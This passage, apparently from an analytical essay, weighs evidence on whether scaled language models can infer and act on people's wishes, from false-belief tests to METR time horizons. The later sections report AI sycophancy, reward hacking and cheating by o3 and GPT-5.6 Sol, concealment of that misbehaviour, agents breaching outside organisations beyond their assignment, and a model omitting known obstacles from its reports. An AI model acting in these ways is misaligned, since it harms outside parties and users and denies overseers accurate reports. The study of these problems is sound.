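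These results make it hard to maintain that models only repeat what they have read. But developers can give models enormous amounts of practice in mathematics and check the results automatically, so solving a new mathematics problem is weaker evidence that a model can handle a new kind of work. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared benchmarks on which the leading models' scores had bunched together. Top scores were nearly perfect on all the mathematics benchmarks but stuck well below the maximum on most of the writing ones. Majumdar's explanation is that writing requests leave out information that determines what a good answer is, and that scale can't supply it.

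### Two famous failures

Critics of scaling often cite *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' scores fell. Scores fell further when the problems included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice as many as on the first day, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites the paper as evidence that seemingly meaningless changes can shift scores drastically.

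Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain much of the variation between versions with different names and numbers. If a model gets 90% of problems right on average, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the same model could easily score 86% on one set and 93% on another. Chance is a weaker explanation for the errors caused by irrelevant remarks, such as the one about kiwis. But stronger models were already less vulnerable to such remarks in 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points and the worst-affected model lost about 65.

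The second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the method. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs".

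A stack of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. If the model couldn't correct its mistakes, even rare ones would ruin most long solutions, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. The original paper also marked the models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

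Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, used a small language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software split the job into single moves and had several copies of the model vote on each one. The result shows that extra inference compute and scaffolding can overcome the unreliability that Shojaee and colleagues observed. It doesn't show that the model could have discovered the strategy, because the researchers supplied it.

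### Do models represent how things work?

A model that understands how a situation works should cope better when the situation changes. The networks mentioned earlier that contain traces of a game board come from research that began with Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the numbers the first one computed during a game. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares.

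A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the numbers inside Othello-GPT so that they represented a disc as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using this internal board to choose legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues got a different result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on orbits in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have learned this easily. But its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on the solar systems tested. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough for predicting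 orbits, which Kepler also described accurately before anyone knew the law of gravity.

The two results are compatible because a network needs to learn only as much about the world as its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello and found that they tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. All these networks were tiny compared with today's leading models, and none had been trained on a wide range of tasks.

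Newer evidence comes from games played by Astra, a leading model. Astra kept notes, in a shorthand it had made up, on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. When it could run code, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This meets LeCun's definition of a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, although Astra wrote much of its model down as text and code. But the games are deterministic, meaning an action always has the same result in the same situation, so they are much easier to predict than people.

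### A test both sides could accept

A benchmark becomes less informative when developers train for it. Four leading developers reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025, which gave each a reason to train models on similar puzzles, even if none saw the hidden ones. Kearns lists other problems, including test questions that leak into training data, selective reporting and wrong answer keys. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. Kearns found that when a common statistical method was used to extract underlying abilities from many scores, the results mostly reflected model size.

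A fairer test would need formats that no developer had seen. After developers had fixed their models' parameters, an independent group could write tasks in ten new formats and test both the models and people with no relevant practice. The models could use any general-purpose memory and tools, but no software made for the test. To isolate the effect of scale, the group would compare small and large models from one family with the same post-training. Some tasks should leave the goal partly open, because such tasks are common in office work but absent from ARC-AGI-3.

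Sutskever would be right if models did much worse than people on the new formats despite matching them on ARC-AGI-3. Supporters of scaling would have a strong case if the gap were small or shrank steadily as models got larger. The group could run the test only once, because developers could train models on the formats as soon as they became public. The best systems struggled with ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but they reached a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after its release.

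## Whether models infer what people want

The goal of an ARC game is fixed and a player can find it by experimenting, but an autonomous partner has to infer goals that exist only in another person's head. Supporters of scaling expect larger models to get better at this, because predicting what people write requires some understanding of what they believe and want. Some wishes leave no evidence, so researchers test models on beliefs and wishes that an attentive listener could work out.

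### False beliefs and transparent bags

Psychologists measure theory of mind in children with false-belief tasks. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. A child who knows about the popcorn has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, but children who can't yet separate Sam's knowledge from their own say popcorn.

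Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 newly written false-belief tasks in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task had eight scenarios, most of them controls in which the character's belief was true. A model had to get all eight right to pass, so one that got each scenario right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the tasks. The oldest models passed none. Two OpenAI models from late 2022 and early 2023 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-old children. OpenAI changed its training methods over those years as well as the size of its models, so the rise is weaker evidence for scale than it looks.

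In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had already made small changes to an early version of Kosinski's stories and tested GPT-3.5 on them. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as Sam's belief. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. An extra space in one prompt changed the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate.

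Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table. The argument is sound, but it assumes that people would pass the altered tests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave tests altered in this way to 757 people, who failed half of them. Strachan and colleagues also note that a wrong answer about a transparent bag may come from not thinking about the properties of plastic, and have little to do with understanding minds.

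Their main experiment compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs, better on hints and irony, and worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa says they are horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead which answer was more likely, GPT-4 got every item right. It had made the inference but usually didn't state it, and an AI partner that did this would ask its owner too many questions. Llama 2 outscored people on the original faux pas test, but further tests suggested that it tended to assume characters were ignorant whatever the story said.

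All these models are now obsolete, and newer ones are more likely to have been trained on text about Sam and her popcorn. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend borrowing methods from research on animals, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with theory of mind. Researchers have since moved towards tests in which a model has to act on what it infers.

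### Using a belief to predict or act

In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues used language models to help write 1,147 two-sentence stories, and had people check every one. In a typical story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

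| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The two Llama models come from the same family, so comparing them best shows the effect of size. The larger one, with fifty times as many parameters, was better at saying what Mary knew and what she would do, but far worse at judging whether her behaviour was reasonable. The small model was probably guessing, while the large one was consistently wrong, judging Mary as if she should have known about the mould. The word "reasonable" may partly explain these errors, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever the buyer knows, but Gu and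 colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently.

The two best models on the last two questions had both been trained to reason, but so had GPT-5, which did much worse. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Setting o1 to high reasoning effort raised its score for predicting behaviour only from 58.8% to 60.2%, which is within the margin of error.

Reminding a model of its previous answer helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had information about Mary's awareness but wasn't using it. When the prompt included its own answer about her awareness, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging it. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would alert animal control, without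 considering that he didn't know about the snake. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may have closed some of this gap.

Even the question about Mary's behaviour requires only predicting what somebody else will do, whereas a partner has to choose its own action. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Models gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. A model that kept playing at random would score, on average, 1 point per round less than one that always played the winning move.

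The largest Llama 2 chat model predicted 92% of its partner's moves but still fell 0.86 points per round short of the best play. It would have fallen only 0.12 short if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions. A small program that counted past moves fell 0.08 short. The chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters fell short by 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86. Those differences are smaller than the margins of error, so size had little effect here.

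Reasoning training helped more. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters played about as well as the counting program, although it predicted only 64% of its partner's moves when asked. When the partner began to react to its earlier moves, the model did very well in a game that rewards coordination but only slightly better than random play in Rock, Paper, Scissors. This weakness matters for an AI partner because an assistant's owner also reacts to what it does. Based on their results, Riemer and colleagues doubt that models can adapt reliably to individual people while the models' parameters stay fixed.

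### Guessing what a partner can't know

A newer experiment gives the strongest sign that overall capability helps. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy played a character with a profession. To invent an example, one might be a chef and the other a sailor, and the words might be "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "time".

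If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "galley", which suits both professions. If the chef knows about the sailor but the sailor doesn't know about the chef, the chef should see that the sailor has no reason to think of kitchens, and both should choose "anchor". If neither knows anything about the other, they should ignore their professions and choose "time".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games in the second, though two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in just 6%. Usually the player who knew more didn't account for what the other player didn't know. An assistant would make the same mistake if it read every file in the accounts folder and then wrote to the owner as if she had read them too. In the third situation, even Gemini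 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew.

The other models included four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and none of them performed nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This ability may appear only in models much larger than 27 billion parameters, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also trained differently from Gemma 3. It also had the advantages of having written the scenarios for the experiment and of being paired with a copy of itself, which is an easier partner than a person because both copies tend to reason alike.

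### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely put everything they want into their first message. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into "shards". The first shard gives the general aim, and a simulated user reveals the others one by one. The owner of the accounts folder might start with "sort this folder", then mention that the auditor will look at two years, and later that the originals must stay unaltered. The models did worse this way than when they received the complete instructions in one message. They had the same information by the end, so missing information can't be the reason.

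*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) identifies three main failures in long conversations. Models lose track of requirements that the user mentioned only in passing, they connect a word like "it" to the wrong earlier item, and they produce finished work before its preconditions are met. On the last of these, the best and worst models were only 15 percentage points apart and longer reasoning brought only small gains, which suggests that more inference compute won't stop models from acting too soon. The ability to keep up with a changing situation correlated only moderately with the ability to remember details, so a longer context window may not be enough for a model to follow a user who changes her mind.

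Targeted training is an obvious alternative. *Found in Conversation* (2026) proposes that models teach themselves to perform as well when a request is spread over many short messages as when it arrives in one long message. Another 2026 method uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for holding back an answer as well as for answering correctly.

*UserBench* (2025) tests whether agents can draw out a simulated user's hidden preferences. The researchers observed that agents often seem helpful because they answer quickly, but overlook what the user wants. Developers can also train agents on the test and adjust its penalties for wasted steps. *UserRL* (2025) builds on *UserBench* with eight training environments, including one for travel and one about guessing intentions. A language model plays the user.

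The October 2026 paper *EAU* describes a newer training method for such agents. One of the tests it uses, τ²-bench, covers customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The user has tools that the agent can't operate, so the agent must talk her through the steps. It succeeds only if her account ends up in the right state. This is closer to real help than answering a multiple-choice question about Mary. But somebody wrote down the right final state in advance, so the test covers only users who know what they want.

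### Coding agents that should ask

Clarifying questions are convenient to study in software because automatic tests show whether the finished program does what the user needed. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from real programming tasks and measures three skills separately: detecting missing information, asking a useful question, and using the answer. Models had trouble distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about an incomplete request, they obtained vital details and performed up to 74% better than they did alone.

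This suggests that the bottleneck is recognising when a request is incomplete. An agent that can't do this will overestimate its chance of guessing right and carry on without asking, even if it could have asked good questions. The improvement of up to 74% came from interaction and didn't require a larger model.

*ClarEval* (2026) takes clear tasks and makes them vague in several ways, such as replacing technical terms with everyday language. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" becomes "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". It also instructs the agent to ask questions if a request is ambiguous. This makes the test easier than real work, where users rarely give that reminder and the agent has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

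An agent also has to choose questions whose answers will help it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about software tasks, aiming to reduce the burden on users. If this works, it supports broad scaling only under a generous definition that counts a change of reward as an incremental improvement.

### Training for the whole conversation

Developers usually reward single answers, as Laidlaw and colleagues complained. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead trains a model for the value of the whole conversation.

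In an invented example, a user asks a model for an article but doesn't say who the readers are. The finished article is worth 10 points to her, minus 1 for each exchange it takes. If the model writes a draft immediately, it guesses the readers correctly half the time, for a score of 9. When it guesses wrong, she needs three more exchanges to correct the article, for a score of 6, so the average is 7.5. If the model first asks who the readers are, the article always takes two exchanges and scores 8. A rater who saw only the first reply would probably prefer the draft, because the other reply would be only a question.

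The researchers also had people write documents with an assistant and rate the assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. Under the form's criteria, follow-up questions that moved the document forward earned credit, and only an assistant that clearly understood the user throughout earned the highest scores. These ratings are better than judging a single reply, but they still measure whether people feel understood rather than whether the assistant understood them.

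Training a model on theory of mind itself has been less useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two prompting methods and fine-tuning on theory-of-mind stories to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and also trained Llama with reinforcement learning. The methods raised scores on the usual story tests. They then tested the improved models in conversations with simulated users about exam questions, programming and document editing, using *CollabLLM*'s procedure for the last two.

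None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on these practical tasks. The best version of GPT-4o scored 83.43% on the exam questions, compared with 83.18% for the original, and one fine-tuned Llama model lost more than six points on physics. The methods did improve GPT-4o's replies in conversations about emotional problems. But when Gong and colleagues asked 100 people to talk to different versions and rank the replies, the gains were often too small for participants to notice.

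Physics questions are a poor test of social understanding, since a student who asks one mostly wants the right answer. The models tested were also old. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a rising score on stories about Sam or Mary as evidence that a model has become a better partner. Training on the conversation itself at least rewards the behaviour users need.

### Simulated users and real ones

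Simulated users make these experiments affordable, but their intentions may be easier to infer than those of real users. A simulated user usually has its wishes written in its prompt and is ready to state them when asked. A real user, such as the owner of the accounts folder, has no such prompt. She may be vague or annoyed, answer a different question from the one asked, or realise only later that she meant something else.

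*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two problems. Simulated users behave differently from people, for instance in how polite and wordy they are. Automatic scores can also differ from the ratings people would give. If a test requires one particular final state, it fails an agent that solved the problem in another valid way, and it may not distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. An agent trained with simulated users like these could become very good at serving them and improve much less with people.

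### Reading people in order to please them

A sycophantic model sacrifices accuracy or good judgement to agree with users or flatter them. To do this well, it has to work out what they think, so sycophancy can be a sign of good inference used badly. It resembles reward hacking, but occurs in conversation. Suppose the owner mentions that she is fairly sure the second March ledger is the final one, but the assistant has found evidence that it isn't. A sycophantic assistant correctly detects her opinion and withholds the evidence.

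In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Models become flattering partly because people reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined human ratings that Anthropic had used for training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models that imitate their ratings sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured increased as a model with 52 billion parameters went through reinforcement learning.

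*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among its highly rated answers than among its answers in general. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 50% of its top-rated ones do, training that favours the top-rated answers will raise the share of flattering answers above 30%. The paper also derives a correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the usual result of training as little as possible. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to recognise sycophancy, which is difficult.

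Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more likely to repeat users' opinions. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Google's PaLM did so 19.8% more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and another 10.0% more often at 540 billion. Training the model to follow instructions increased this tendency, while fine-tuning it on specially written examples reduced it. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a later test of 17 models, SYCON Bench, in which larger models and those with reasoning training resisted pressure better. Alignment tuning, which is meant to make models follow people's preferences, weakened their resistance.

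Both findings may be right, because the tests differ. The PaLM researchers used opinion questions with no correct answer and counted how often a model repeated the user's view. SYCON Bench measures how soon a model adopts a user's view under repeated pressure. A larger model could be better both at inferring what a user thinks and at keeping a well-supported answer. In that case, size would improve intention inference, and training would determine how the model used it.

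Recent models seem to give slightly less unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that, over roughly 4,000 automated investigations each, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's own scale for these behaviors, which runs from 1 to 10, with lower being better. A model could score well on this scale and still leave out an unwelcome fact.

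Researchers disagree about where kindness ends and sycophancy begins. *ELEPHANT* (2025) extends the concept of sycophancy to include "social sycophancy", which means protecting a person's self-image too much, for example by hedging or accepting her account of a conflict. *FIGS* (2026) objects that *ELEPHANT*'s scoring treats warmth as a fault. In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, replies written to be as cold as possible passed *ELEPHANT*'s test, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. Someone who has just lost her job may want sympathy as well as an honest opinion, and a partner that withholds sympathy has misunderstood what she wants.

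### Separating size from training

Tests increasingly include the best models. *RealCLI* (2026), which evaluates how people and agents work together at a computer's command line, covers 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor. But developers change a model's training along with its size, so comparing their products can't show which change made a model better at understanding users.

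A more informative study would use four assistants from one family, two small and two large. One of each size would have extra training to improve the value of whole conversations. Several hundred real people would bring their own work. Before starting, each person would privately write down what they wanted, and they could revise the note whenever they changed their mind. Some requests would be complete, others would leave out something important, and a few would come from people who were mistaken about their own files. A human assistant would do a sample of the same jobs.

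The researchers would ask each assistant what it thought the person wanted and compare its answer with her note. They would count both the unnecessary questions it asked and the necessary ones it failed to ask. Some weeks later, after she had used the finished work, they would compare that work with the final version of her note instead of asking whether she had enjoyed the conversation.

Supporters of scaling would have a strong case if the large assistant without extra training came close to the human assistant. If the small assistant with extra training did better than the large one without it, intention inference would depend mainly on what developers reward. A third possibility is that the large assistants would describe people's wishes more accurately than the small ones but produce finished work that was no closer to the notes, much as happened with Mary and her mouldy chips.

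## Whether models act on what people want during long autonomous work

A model that can accurately describe what a person wants may still complete a task for her in a way she would reject, and she is less likely to notice in time if it works alone for hours. Agents are taking on longer tasks, and scaling is more likely to produce an autonomous partner if they also continue to act on what people want as those tasks get longer.

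### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

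*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon at 50% success, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached "at least 16 hours", according to The Decoder.

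The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours for 80% success, a quarter of its horizon for 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger drop, from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the formula, these drops correspond to a *k* of 1 for Mythos Preview and about 0.6 for Opus 4.5. If the curve for Mythos Preview held at higher rates, its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

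The gap is wide because a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can do some long tasks and fail at much shorter ones. An owner who gives an agent a new kind of job doesn't know which of these groups it belongs to. If the failures were consistent, she could learn over time which jobs to keep for herself.

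### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so solving one more of them raises a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR also needs long tasks that the model fails, because without them the fitted curve can't locate the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's 95% confidence interval for its time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

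METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 20, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

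In the update, models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are harder to train for because a program can't easily check the answers.

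### Tidy tests and untidy jobs

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who may take much longer than someone familiar with the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

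Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Work on the accounts folder differs on all these points. The agent may have to wait for a supplier to reply, and a deleted bank statement may cause no trouble until the auditor asks for it.

OpenAI and Google have published figures from their own staff's work. From these, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths he infers from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark task lengths three or four times as long.

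Naam's figures are rough. He raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and researchers also choose which jobs to give an agent. But METR's results on messy tasks point in the same direction. The time horizon is good evidence that agents can do longer technical work, but much weaker evidence that people could leave them alone with jobs that depend on unstated wishes.

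### Knowing the intention and cheating anyway

Even on clearly specified tasks, agents don't always do what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the work. METR found this in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks and about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run.

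METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable, so it didn't always identify the problem.

METR then tried clearer instructions, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to exploit the test in most runs. It also planned to do this in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, though METR thinks the scenario was probably too contrived to look real. People who took METR's tests earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

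Reminding o3 of what the user wanted hardly changed its behaviour, although a reminder had helped models a great deal in the example of Mary and her mouldy chips. A better understanding of the user would therefore have done little to prevent these cases.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

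| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these values robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as failures makes the most sense for someone who needs the job done properly. But this may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried.

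By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon about six times as long as o3's 110 minutes, but its record on cheating had not improved to match. This shows that a longer horizon doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to what the user wants, though two models can't establish a trend, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour at times. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed this and shared it. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

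### Agents that went beyond their assignment

During 2026, several agents took unauthorised actions outside tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

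Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that had been running since April. According to the Anadolu Agency, the company had misconfigured the evaluations. OpenAI assigned more people to safety and alignment work after the Hugging Face incident. Its November report, *Research acceleration*, says the effort OpenAI's researchers recorded on this work rose 77% between January and September.

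In September, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test counted completed attacks, the gap could mean that Astra was less faithful to its instructions, or that Sol, the less capable model, tried just as often but failed more. The distinction hardly matters to the people affected, since a more capable agent does more damage when it oversteps.

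Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is encouraging that OpenAI detected the fault before release, but the case also shows that a developer can make a newer model without getting the reliability it wanted.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. According to its safety document, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In the accounts example, the owner could receive a tidy folder and a summary that didn't mention the unresolved bank statement.

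### Poor inference, bad incentives or unclear instructions

Poor inference could explain some of these failures. Over a long job, an agent may lose track of a requirement that the user mentioned only once, as models do in long conversations. Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He bases this on users' reactions, which were mostly negative, and not on a controlled test. He also says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which suggests its training may be part of the problem.

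The best explanation for o3's behaviour is that its training rewarded high scores. METR points out that exploiting a flawed test is an effective way to earn reward. METR's tests are probably more like the tasks developers use to train models to score well than the conversations they use to train them to follow instructions. An agent may therefore carry habits from score-based training into real work, even when no score is at stake.

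Other experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited loopholes in a set of tests, and a larger budget for it increased the rate slightly. Changes made when the models were used reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These results are evidence against the idea that scaling up reinforcement learning will fix the problem unless developers also change what they reward.

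The high rate of cheating on METR's research tasks also fits. On those tasks o3 could see the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have drawn the model's attention to it. The tasks may also have been harder and used different scaffolding, so METR couldn't attribute the whole difference in cheating to the visible scoring.

Developers have a commercial reason to solve this problem, since customers don't want work that only looks finished. METR thinks more training to follow instructions, in more varied settings, may be enough. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is risky, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the scoring flaw that allowed the cheating instead. That is harder when a person or another model assigns the score, because a convincing but wrong answer can still score well.

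Unclear instructions are a different kind of cause. METR says the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Majumdar gives a way to think about instructions that leave something out. He defines a reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the request resolves:

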